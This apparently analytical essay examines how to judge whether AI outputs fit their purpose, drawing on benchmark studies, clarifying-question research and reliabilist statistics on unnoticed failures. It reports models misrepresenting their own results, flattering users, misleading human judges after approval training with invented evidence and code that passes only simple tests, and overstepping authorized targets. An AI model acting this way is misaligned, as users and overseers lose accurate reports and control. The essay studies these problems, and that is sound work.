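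For its next study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of programming tasks. They reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. They weren't told who or what had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% to allow for inconsistent reviewing. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

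Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic score, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR had also asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any, which made the comparison more favorable to the models.

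The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the program, which are ordinary defects that the tests failed to catch. Others solved the problem but were wordy or ignored the project's standards, and most of the misfits are probably in this group. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were due to code quality alone, where the older model would have failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was clearly worse than Anthropic's models in this respect, so progress on the tests did not automatically bring better code quality.

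METR does not claim that the models were incapable of better work. They had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their changes after a maintainer comments, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The rejected human changes also show that the maintainers' verdicts are an imperfect measure of fit, since one maintainer may accept a change that another would reject.

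Tests can also reject valid work. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, and these can be too strict for a different solution to the same problem. To look for this, METR had maintainers review 31 changes, covering 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected valid work on only one task. However, people had already screened this benchmark for unfair tests, and other benchmarks may be worse.

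### FrontierCode 2.0

The models in METR's studies are now old. The best recent evidence about code comes from *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) by Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. It describes a benchmark of tasks that more than 20 open-source developers built from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Among other things, the tasks test whether a model can infer the constraints and preferences behind an informal request.

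Cognition contrasts this with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, which asks for a faster version of a program for comparing networks. That request names the functions the model can leave out, describes what the hidden tests will compare, and requires a 5,000-fold speedup. The task is very hard, but the model has little to guess about what the requester wants.

Some criteria in FrontierCode 2.0 concern what Cognition calls *thoroughness*, which means meeting the unstated requirements for a correct solution that a model should be able to infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if a request describes a bug in one part of a program and a similar part nearby has the same bug, a thorough model fixes both.

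A solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero. Any other solution gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets. The table shows each model's score on this benchmark and on the previous version, and the share of its earlier score that it kept.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
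| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 52% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 44% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40% |

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for the newer Claude Fable 5.2. Because of how the scoring works, this does not mean maintainers would merge 49.1% of its solutions.

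The two strongest models lost the least when the benchmark became harder, as one would expect if more capable models were better at working out unstated requirements. But the new tasks are also bigger. Their reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average, so weaker models may have lost points simply by making more mistakes. SWE-2's drop from third on the old version to sixth on the new one shows the risk of relying on a single benchmark.

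The overall score does not separate misfits from ordinary defects either. A model can score zero because it fixed only the bug named in the request, which follows the request literally and is a misfit, or because it fixed both bugs but broke something else, which is an ordinary error. A separate score for each type of criterion would be much more useful here, because thoroughness could be improving faster or more slowly than the total.

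Cognition also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells a product for the work it measures. An outside review, Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, gave the previous version a verdict of "Not enough info". That verdict doesn't apply to version 2.0.

### Work without a test suite

Most office work has no tests to pass, so Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried models on its own staff's tasks and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of benchmark results. This 17-point gap suggests that general capability is only a rough guide to whether a model's work will be acceptable.

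Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that in an earlier round in October, six models received 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design. Each model had about as much background as a new employee, its own workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst on tasks that called for broader judgement.

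*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives two examples of poor work from that round. In one, Claude Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic and received many samples of Epoch's style. It put so much into the chart that readers would have struggled to see the point, while Epoch's own designer made a clean, simple one. The model's chart is a misfit because it included the information, but the model had misjudged what the chart was for, or at least how much of the information a reader needed.

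In the other example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. That was an ordinary error, but GPT-6 Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. This second mistake was about the experiment's purpose, since the token limit caused the missing answers, which showed nothing about the models' abilities.

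Poor judgement about what mattered was also part of the problem in November, when models had trouble picking out the key findings of their research. Models also reused existing ideas and settled for their first attempts, but that is more like a lack of originality or persistence. They even preferred their own output to better human work. This makes it harder to rely on a model to notice when its work doesn't fit the request, because a model that rates a cluttered chart above a clearer one has no reason to simplify it.

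The gap is closing for some tasks. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. By October, Epoch had dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step. But Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% is still a failed task, since a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work that fell short. The reviewer has to find what is missing, which requires knowing what the work was for.

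Tax advice offers a clearer example of a consideration the requester didn't know about. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests agents on 50 sets of realistic tax records, including problems that clients may not know to raise. One client, Anna, moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An agent correctly told her that on either date she would still meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains.

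The agent did not mention that the requirement has a deadline. Owners must usually have lived in a home for two of the five years before they sell it, so Anna would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. This would matter only if a January sale slipped by about seven months, but the agent could have told her in one sentence. Surge AI sells data to AI developers and gains from showing that models have more to learn, but the example is convincing without any statistics.

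### Noticing ambiguity, and asking

A model can ask what was meant instead of guessing, and a question takes a few seconds to write. The tests above mostly leave this out. The models METR and Epoch tested had one attempt without help, and Cognition counts it in an agent's favor when it works "without repeated corrections or clarifications". These tests therefore show how well a model does alone, and may understate how useful it is to someone who can answer its questions.

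To ask a useful question, a model first has to separate what a person means from how they phrase it. Kunievsky and Evans (2026) measure this in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*. They say that a model understands intent if its answers stay the same when only the phrasing of a request changes, and differ when the intent changes. To vary the phrasing, they translate a request through a series of very different languages and back into English. They then divide the variation in a model's answers into a share from differences in intent, a share from differences in phrasing, and a remainder that occurs even when the prompt is identical.

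Suppose a model advises people how much of their income to save. It recommends 10% and 14% for two phrasings of a question about saving for a house, and 20% and 24% for two phrasings of a question about retirement. The averages for the two intents are 12% and 22%, so the variance between intents is 25. The variance between phrasings of the same question is 4. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, intent accounts for 25/29 of the variation, or 86%, and phrasing for the other 14%.

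The researchers used this method to test five models from the LLaMA and Gemma families on tasks in areas such as health, finance and travel. Within each family, the larger models usually had a higher share for intent. But the improvement was uneven and often modest, and larger models were more sensitive to phrasing. These were not leading models, so the result is weak evidence about Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

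Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge that the measure tests consistency and not correctness. If the model in the example gave the retirement advice to everyone saving for a house, and the house advice to everyone saving for retirement, intent would still account for 86% of the variation. A model that misreads a request in the same way every time can therefore score very well. All six models in the Ansible study copied the file from the wrong machine, and they might have scored well on a consistency test.

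In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents ask for missing information. They removed details from SWE-bench tasks and let agents question a simulated user who knew the full version. Much of the difficulty was in telling incomplete requests from complete ones. When models did ask questions, they got useful information, and their performance rose by as much as 74% compared with working alone.

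A model can also know how to solve a problem without knowing what to ask about it. In *QuestBench* (2025), Li, Kim and Wang gave models problems with exactly one missing fact and had them choose the question that would supply it. Leading models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40–50% of the time on logic and planning problems. They chose wrongly even on some problems that they could solve once they had the missing fact.

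Real requests usually leave out more than one fact. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulated users who began with vague goals and revealed their preferences gradually. On average, the models' answers matched everything the user wanted only 20% of the time, and even the best models uncovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by asking. All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and findings of this kind tend to become outdated. The distinction between solving a problem and noticing what is missing from it is likely to stay relevant after the percentages have changed.

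More questions are not always better. If a model's best guess is right with probability *q*, a wrong guess costs *L* and a question that settles the matter costs *c*, the model should ask when

(1 − *q*)*L* > *c*

Suppose a wrong guess would waste an hour and answering a question takes the user five minutes. A model that is 90% sure what the user meant should ask, because guessing would waste six minutes on average. At 95% it should guess, because the average falls to three minutes. A model that gets better at inferring intent should therefore ask less often about tasks of a given size. But agents now take on work that lasts many hours, which raises *L*, so even a small doubt can justify a question.

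This rule works only if the model's estimate of *q* is realistic. A model that is 95% sure but right 70% of the time will guess when it should ask, and the user will discover the mistake an hour later, if at all. The rule also assumes that the user knows the answer. Anna could easily have told an agent how likely her sale was to be delayed, but only an agent that knew about the deadline would have had a reason to ask.

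### Too literal and too liberal

Leading developers publish guidance on how their models should interpret requests. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. It says Claude should also consider people's underlying goals and unstated standards, respect their right to make their own decisions, and care about their long-term well-being.

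OpenAI reorganized its guidance, the Model Spec, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the change, which makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Under the new version, models should serve what people value, within limits OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

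In both documents, the wording of a request is only part of the evidence of what someone wants. They differ mainly in emphasis. OpenAI gives instructions a special status as evidence, so a model needs a good reason to depart from them. Anthropic lists several considerations to balance, including well-being, which could give a model more room to conclude that a person would be better off with something they didn't request. But under the constitution, Claude should do something other than what a person asked for only if they explicitly want that.

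Most of the evidence so far concerns misfits caused by reading a request too literally, such as the neighbouring bug that a model leaves alone. The opposite failure is *overreach*, in which a model reads a request too liberally and replaces it with its own idea of the purpose. The person in the first section asked for a customer list sorted by surname in order to find duplicate accounts. A model might guess this purpose from the request and return a list of suspected duplicates instead. Someone who made the same request for a mailing couldn't use that result. Even when the guess is right, the person may want to look through the whole list because they know things about their customers that the model doesn't.

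The February 2025 edition of the Model Spec had a good example of where an assistant should stop. It allowed an assistant to advise a user who was having difficulties with a colleague, but not to contact the colleague on its own initiative. Contacting the colleague would serve the same purpose and might even work, but the user asked for help with a decision, and the assistant would be making it for them.

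A model that overreaches by silently repairing a flawed request also hides the flaw from the person who made it. That person will probably make the same request again, perhaps to a system that takes it literally. A literal answer at least gives them a chance to see the mistake.

Even in software, it is hard to tell thoroughness from overreach. FrontierCode 2.0 rewards a model for fixing the same bug in a part of the program that the request didn't mention. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* lists "scope discipline" among the things its maintainers grade, so a model can also lose points for changing too much. Some of the changes that METR's maintainers rejected had broken unrelated code. Each time, the model has to judge whether the maintainer would see an extra edit as part of the job, and it can't settle that with a general rule about the number of edits.

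Often the safest course is to do what the person asked and mention the rest. The model can return the sorted list and add that 40 pairs of accounts look like duplicates, or fix the reported bug and point out the other one. The requester needs only a moment to read the note and still makes the decision. Such notes are less useful when the model works alone for days and nobody reads them until the end. For long tasks, Anthropic's constitution suggests that Claude find a way to ask a person a question while it continues with other work, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse.

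### Knowing what someone wants and acting on it

The ability to infer what someone meant is separate from the disposition to act on it. A developer's written guidance can't give a model that ability, and a model that has it may still not follow the guidance. Ability and disposition are easy to confuse because a failure of either can produce the same output. The agent that advised Anna may not have known about the August 2027 deadline, or it may have known and left it out because she asked about only two dates.

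A follow-up question would help tell these apart. If someone asked the agent what could go wrong with its advice and it immediately named the deadline, it had the knowledge but had not volunteered it. Similarly, a tester could ask a coding model to list what a maintainer would object to in its finished change, then compare the list with the maintainer's actual objections. Each actual objection that the model predicted would be a requirement it could infer but did not act on. The test would be imperfect because the question prompts the model to look again, but it would show how much of the problem a reminder could solve.

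METR suspected that reminders would solve some of the problem. Each fault in the 2025 study might have been easy to fix if someone had pointed it out, for instance by telling the agent that it had forgotten the documentation. But most of the changes had several such faults, and a person who has to list every one is back to writing a complete specification.

METR also suggested a reason why a model might do less than it could. Developers train models partly on tasks that a program can score automatically, and those scores usually leave out documentation and readability. A model may therefore understand the maintainers' standards well but have had little training in meeting them. If so, a larger model with the same training would understand the standards even better but might still not follow them. The remedy would be to reward documentation and readability directly, and METR suggested AI judges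 as one possible way to do this.

Getting better at inferring what users want to hear can also make a model's answers less useful. One of the three findings that grew stronger in Queen and Zou's study was that models' praise follows the user's preference. To flatter someone this way, a model has to pick up what they would like to hear. But a writer who asks for an opinion on a draft usually wants to improve it, and agreement doesn't help with that.

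OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorized target in 0% of test cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that models' tendency to overstep limits can change a great deal between generations. But in such a test someone has already decided what the target is. Users who never thought to set a limit still depend on the model to guess what limit they would have set.

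## Can a track record show that outputs fit their purpose?

Someone who can't see how a model works out what they meant might still trust it because its guesses have kept turning out well. If people can score whether each output served its purpose, they can build a track record without understanding how any of the outputs work. A system that did well on its last thousand requests will probably do well on the next one of the same kind.

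### The case for trusting the record

People rely on experts in much the same way, going by how things usually turn out. A patient who can't read an electrocardiogram takes the cardiologist's advice, and few drivers could check the load calculations for a bridge before crossing it. Doctors also rely on past results. As Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, people used aspirin long before anyone understood how it worked.

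Philosophers call the general idea *reliabilism*, the view that a person is justified in holding a belief if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. If a reliable espresso machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good than if an unreliable machine had made today's by luck, and the drinker can rely on this without knowing how the machine works.

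Durán and Formanek apply this to computer simulations, which take far more steps than any person could check. Under their *computational reliabilism*, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence for this comes from outside the simulation, and they list four sources of it:

- Verification and validation, which compare the program with its mathematical model and its results with the world.
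- Robustness analysis, which looks at whether differently built models give the same result.
- The history of successful and failed implementations.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and treats an output as true if it is adequate for the purpose at hand. That makes fitness for purpose part of what "reliable" means, so the theory seems to support trusting a good track record.

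Durán, however, does not think high accuracy is enough. In 2016 two computer scientists trained a neural network on about 1,850 ID photos to sort people into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5. When they retrained it on random labels, it did no better than chance, which suggested that it hadn't scored well just by memorizing photos. Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because of their face, however well the network performs, since criminality depends on laws and social conditions. The network met its stated criterion of matching the labels but was still unfit for its purpose.

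Durán therefore asks for more than technical performance. An algorithm's builders should put sound scientific concepts into it, and a wider community should test and debate its results. So even a leading defender of reliabilism does not claim that a high pass rate shows that outputs fit their purpose. The better argument for trusting a track record relies on what happened when people used the outputs.

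### What the record counts

Suppose an AI system has handled 300 requests of one kind and nobody has complained. The next request is of the same kind, so the system isn't moving to a new domain. Unlike a test suite, the people who received the outputs had their own purposes and could object if an output didn't serve them.

Statisticians use the *rule of three* for records like this. If each output draws a complaint with probability *c*, the chance that 300 independent outputs draw none is (1 − *c*)^300. That chance falls to 5% when *c* is about 1%, so we can be 95% confident that the complaint rate is below about 1%. For *n* outputs with no complaints, the limit is roughly 3/*n*. Drug companies use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

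But the requester cares about the misfit rate, *m*. If each misfit leads to a complaint with probability *d*, then *c* = *md*, and the limit on the misfit rate is

*m* < 3/(*nd*)

For 300 outputs this is about 1% divided by *d*.

| Chance that a misfit leads to a complaint (*d*) | Limit on the misfit rate after 300 outputs without a complaint | Outputs without a complaint needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
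| 1 | 1% | 300 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 600 |
| 0.12 | 8% | 2,500 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 6,000 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 30,000 |
| 0.001 | No limit | 300,000 |

The limit becomes useless well before *d* reaches zero. If *d* is 0.001 and every one of the 300 outputs is a misfit, there is still a 74% chance that nobody complains.

Vets face the same problem when they try to show that a country's cattle are free of an infection. They can't test every animal, and the tests miss some infected ones. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, explain that vets usually suppose the infection is present at some low rate, then calculate how likely their tests would have been to find nothing. A test's sensitivity, the share of infected animals it detects, corresponds to *d*. Vets usually have an estimate of it, whereas people who delegate work to AI seldom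 know what share of misfits they would notice.

The calculation for AI outputs rests on several assumptions:

- The 300 outputs are representative of the ones to come.
- Misfits occur, and people notice them, independently. If a system misreads the same word in all 300 requests, the record is closer to one trial than to 300.
- *d* covers the whole path to a complaint. Someone has to notice the misfit, bother to say so and reach whoever keeps the count, all before the count ends.
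- Every misfit has the same *d*. If some are easy to notice and others almost impossible, the record limits only the easy ones.

Mistaken complaints are not a problem here. They could only add to the count, and the count is zero.

How much a record without complaints should raise people's confidence depends on *d*, even if the limit is a worst case and they may have other reasons to expect good work. Suppose they think it equally likely that a system never produces misfits or that it produces them 20% of the time. With *d* at 0.05, 300 outputs without a complaint raise the probability that it never produces misfits from 50% to 95%. With *d* at 0.005, they raise it only to 57%, so anyone who trusts the system is relying almost entirely on what they believed beforehand.

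We also can't work out *d* from the complaints alone. A complaint rate of 1% could mean that 1% of outputs are misfits and people notice them all, or that 20% are misfits and people notice one in twenty. Telling these cases apart requires another way of counting misfits. Computational reliabilism supports this demand, because Durán and Formanek require each source of evidence for reliability to be reliable too. A researcher can't trust a simulation that depends on random numbers if the random-number generator is faulty. Similarly, a reliabilist who cites an absence of complaints should have evidence that misfits lead to complaints.

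### How often people notice

A misfit is *visible* if someone who uses the output or lives with its results notices the misfit and says so, and *invisible* otherwise. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, made a similar distinction for failures of every kind, including plain errors. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to classify 100,000 English-language conversations between people and ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, and it labeled 62,557 as having failed in some way. The user reacted to the problem in 12% of these, gave no sign of noticing it in 79%, and reacted to some problems but missed others in the remaining 9%.

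One of the three most common patterns was the "silent mismatch", a misfit in which the answer serves a different goal from the user's but is plausible enough that nobody comments on it. Silent mismatches outnumbered all visible failures combined.

These figures suggest a *d* of 12% to 21%, depending on how one counts the mixed cases, but the true value could be higher or lower. In 63% of the conversations the user wrote only one message, so there was no later message in which they could object to the answer. In longer conversations, the invisible share of failures was 50%. Some people had probably noticed the problem and left without mentioning it, and others may have discovered it later. On the other hand, Claude could not count misfits that it failed to recognize, and those are probably harder for users to notice too. A second AI model agreed with 94% of Claude's judgements, but both models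 could miss the same misfits.

Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They add that most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this is weak evidence about *d*, because the original users never saw the new answers and so could not react to them.

Researchers have better estimates for drug side effects because they can count cases independently and compare the total with official reports. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which large areas of skin detach. Only 4% of the cases reached the national monitoring programme. *Adverse Drug Reactions in a Tertiary Care Emergency Medicine Ward* found that only 2 of 146 reactions had reached the national authority.

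A patient whose skin is coming off is hard to overlook, so the Canadian figure mostly reflects a failure to report. A complaint count for an AI system also depends on people both noticing a problem and reporting it. Official guidance tells drug companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from voluntary reports, and AI companies should apply the same rule to complaints.

### What makes misfits visible

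People can often notice a misfit from its consequences, without understanding the output. A visitor to a website can find that the checkout button does nothing without reading the code. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where code either runs or doesn't and many users are experts. Silent mismatches were more associated with creative writing and, to a lesser extent, design.

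Some consequences take longer to appear. If Anna, the client in the tax test, sells her condo after the deadline that the agent failed to mention, she will learn about the deadline from her tax bill. Someone has to wait for that outcome and connect it to the advice, which may be years old by then. Until the outcome is due, the advice shouldn't count towards *n*.

Asking people directly also helps. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, note that researchers who actively look for side effects, for instance with checklists, find substantially more than those who wait for reports. A company could do the same by choosing 50 customers at random each month and asking what they did with the output and whether it worked. It would also find out which customers never used the output, and it can learn very little about fit from those cases.

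To measure *d*, a company could slip 50 known misfits into the work that its reviewers check. If the reviewers flag 10 of them, *d* is about 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%. Three hundred outputs that passed the same review without an objection would then put the upper limit on the misfit rate between 3% and 9%. This method only measures how well reviewers catch the kinds of misfit that somebody thought to plant.

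Varied users help when many people rely on the same output, such as a program or a public report. If each of *k* people independently notices a flaw with probability *d*, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *d*)^*k*

If each person has a 5% chance of noticing that an output doesn't fit its purpose (*d* = 0.05), 20 people would have a 64% chance of catching the problem. They need to differ in what they know and what they use the output for, because 20 people with the same background may all miss it.

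It makes sense to trust doctors and engineers in large part because autopsies, accident inquiries, second opinions and lawsuits find some of the failures that patients and drivers would miss. A person who trusts a cardiologist benefits from this checking without doing any of it. An AI system with as many satisfied clients deserves the same confidence only if somebody checks its work as thoroughly.

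### What keeps misfits hidden

Harm can be too slow or too spread out for anyone to trace it to its cause. If the town council had built the treatment plant without corrosion control, residents would have drunk water that looked and tasted normal. Some of them might have been ill years later, but few would have connected their illness with the plant's design, so the council could have gone 300 weeks without a complaint.

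One-off tasks leave almost no record. A town builds a treatment plant once in a generation, and a company may merge with only one competitor. The system may have done similar work for other clients, but each client sees only its own result and has nothing to compare it with.

That lack of comparison also affects routine work. Someone who asks for a summary of the research on a disease can't tell that it left out an important paper if they don't know the paper exists. They would thank the AI for an adequate summary as well as for an excellent one. They never see the better summary they could have had, as in the cases where Kimball's statisticians gave the right answer but not the best one.

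Medicine has a serious version of this problem. Durán and the ethicist Karin Jongsma argue that doctors can justifiably believe a reliable medical algorithm without seeing how it works. In reply, Véliz and colleagues describe a patient who has surgery for a tumour that would never have threatened their health. The patient recovers, so the surgery seems successful and it is hard to tell that it was unnecessary. Véliz and colleagues say that only a randomized trial, which assigns some patients by chance to the algorithm's recommendations and others to different care, can reveal such overtreatment.

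"Only" is probably too strong. Doctors might also become suspicious if one region operated twice as often as another with no gain in survival. But they would need some comparison, which counting each patient's outcome separately doesn't provide. A trial can show that a treatment does more harm than good without anyone knowing why, so this evidence still comes from outcomes and doesn't require understanding the algorithm. Somebody must first choose which outcomes to compare, and Véliz and colleagues point out that an algorithm may already contain a judgement about such things as how much pain is worth how much extra life.

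Finally, the people who rate the outputs may share the requester's blind spot. If a hundred councils have never heard of corrosion control, all of them will rate the design without it as excellent. Here *d* is zero for every rater, so adding more raters makes no difference. The same applies to an AI rater that misses the same things as the system it rates.

### When a system learns from approval

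The calculation so far treats *d* as fixed, but *d* can change when developers use complaints and ratings to improve their systems. Suppose 20% of a system's outputs are misfits. Half of these are of a kind that people notice 50% of the time, and half are of a kind they notice 1% of the time, so the complaint rate is 5.1%. If the developer uses the complaints to eliminate every misfit of the first kind, the complaint rate falls by 98%, to 0.1%, but the misfit rate falls only by half, to 10%.

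The system is better than it was, and nobody has deceived anyone. But the record now looks nearly perfect even though one output in ten still doesn't fit its purpose, because people seldom notice the misfits that remain. Durán argues that visibly successful practices tend to last while less successful ones die out. That is a fair reason to trust old methods, but this selection can't remove failures that nobody sees.

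Training on approval might also make the remaining failures harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people are likely to approve of. The team used it to train small models, of about 7 billion parameters, to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People judged 250 outputs from each model before and after the training, and had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

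Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points in the three versions of the experiment, while correctness barely changed. In one version, people approved 41% of the wrong answers before the training and 65% afterwards. Some of the trained models' arguments used invented evidence, and some of their programs passed the judges' simple tests but failed on harder inputs. Strictly speaking, these were errors, and they count as misfits only if approval is taken to be the stated criterion, as it in effect was during training.

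Later work has undermined this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model, which scored the answers during training, was never given the stories. The model in training was given only the beginning of each story, which made about 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could raise its score mainly by learning to sound correct.

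Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three versions with the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, where guessing would give about 50%. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original effect therefore depended on details of the setup. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation. Many real evaluators do have limited information, but that doesn't explain why the model being trained should see only a fraction of the story.

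The new experiment didn't repeat the part with human judges or test the other two versions. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimizing for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. They say this has happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users rather than on the paid annotators' judgements used in standard training. Consistent with this, Queen and Zou found that models' praise follows the user's preference, more strongly in newer models. The 2024 experiment is best read as an early demonstration of how the problem could arise, and its numbers are weak evidence about current models. Developers who train on approval should measure *d* again afterwards, since an old estimate may be too high.

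### When a record is enough

Reliability evidence can establish fit when these conditions hold:

- The record covers what happened when people used the outputs. Passing a test or pleasing a rater on delivery is not enough.
- Someone has estimated *d* without relying on the complaints, and has done so for the kinds of misfit that matter. To show that the misfit rate is below *m*, the record then needs about 3/(*md*) outputs without a complaint.
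- Enough time has passed for the consequences to appear.
- The system, its tasks and its surroundings have stayed the same. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that correctly expects more severe cancer near a toxic factory, then overdiagnoses local patients after the factory closes.
- The developer has not trained the system on the signal that the record counts, or has measured *d* again since.
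- People can accept the misfits that the limit still allows. A 1% limit is compatible with 100 misfits in the next 10,000 outputs.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised the last point as an objection to reliabilism. Suppose a face-recognition program has an excellent record of identifying suspects and then names an innocent person. One mistake hardly changes its success rate, but Humphreys argued that a single error can be serious enough to justify withdrawing trust. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that such errors occur when some indicator of reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing, and sets out conditions for suspending or revising trust. This is a sensible way to respond to a known error, but it is less useful for invisible misfits, which give nobody a reason to look for the faulty indicator. When one misfit could be disastrous,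 people need evidence about that danger before they rely on the system, however long its record.

Many ordinary tasks meet the conditions. Suppose an AI system plans a bakery's morning deliveries, and a test with deliberately delayed vans has shown that shops phone about 90% of the time when their bread is late. After 3,000 deliveries without a call, the bakery can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.11% were late, and nobody there has to understand the routing. But the lack of calls doesn't show whether a different route would have used half the fuel. To find that out, the bakery would have to try another route or ask someone who knows about routing.

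## Does judging fit require understanding the work?

A bakery can infer from a lack of complaints that its bread arrived on time, but someone has to look at the delivery routes to find out whether they wasted fuel. When no record can show whether an output fits, someone has to judge the work itself, and people disagree about how much of it the judge must understand.

### The client and the expert

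In the comedy sketch "The Expert", a client asks for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains at length that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argues that this is what usually happens when people delegate intellectual work they could not do themselves. The essay is about alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, but most of the argument applies to any delegated work.

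At best, the expert ignores the incoherent parts of the request and does the right thing, perhaps adding something silly but harmless to please the client. At worst, the expert delivers something that looks right and hides the problems. The work can also go wrong without dishonesty. The client and the expert may each wrongly believe they have understood the other, or the expert may guess wrong, in good faith, about what the client wants.

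The client also has to choose the expert. Wentworth quotes the programmer Paul Graham, who argues that people without good taste can't recognize a good designer. Developers face the same problem when they train an AI system on their own approval, because people who can't tell expert writing from a confident imitation will reward both. A client who doesn't notice a failure can't learn from it, so trial and error doesn't help.

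In Wentworth's main example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internals and finds that it is only predicting what text would follow such a question on the internet. Their manager concludes that they can trust the answer because the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. The inspection was accurate, but the answer was not a forecast of the results. The example shows that a team can know how a model produced an output and still misjudge what the output is useful for. This particular mistake looks dated, since developers now train models to answer questions.

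Better design can prevent some mistakes. Pilots of one aircraft kept retracting the landing gear by accident because its lever was identical to the one for the flaps, until someone put a small rubber wheel on the gear lever. But the designer had to know which mistake to prevent. Wentworth therefore expects the client's ignorance to be the main bottleneck, and advises people who hope to delegate alignment research to learn more about alignment themselves. He thinks even incomplete knowledge usually helps.

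That last claim holds better for some work than for other work. Suppose a plan has ten independent flaws, any of which would make it useless, and a reviewer has a 10% chance of spotting each one. The reviewer has a 65% chance of finding at least one and rejecting the plan. If the plan has only one flaw, that chance is 10%. A little knowledge therefore protects a client much less against nearly good work than against bad work, and better AI systems will produce more nearly good work.

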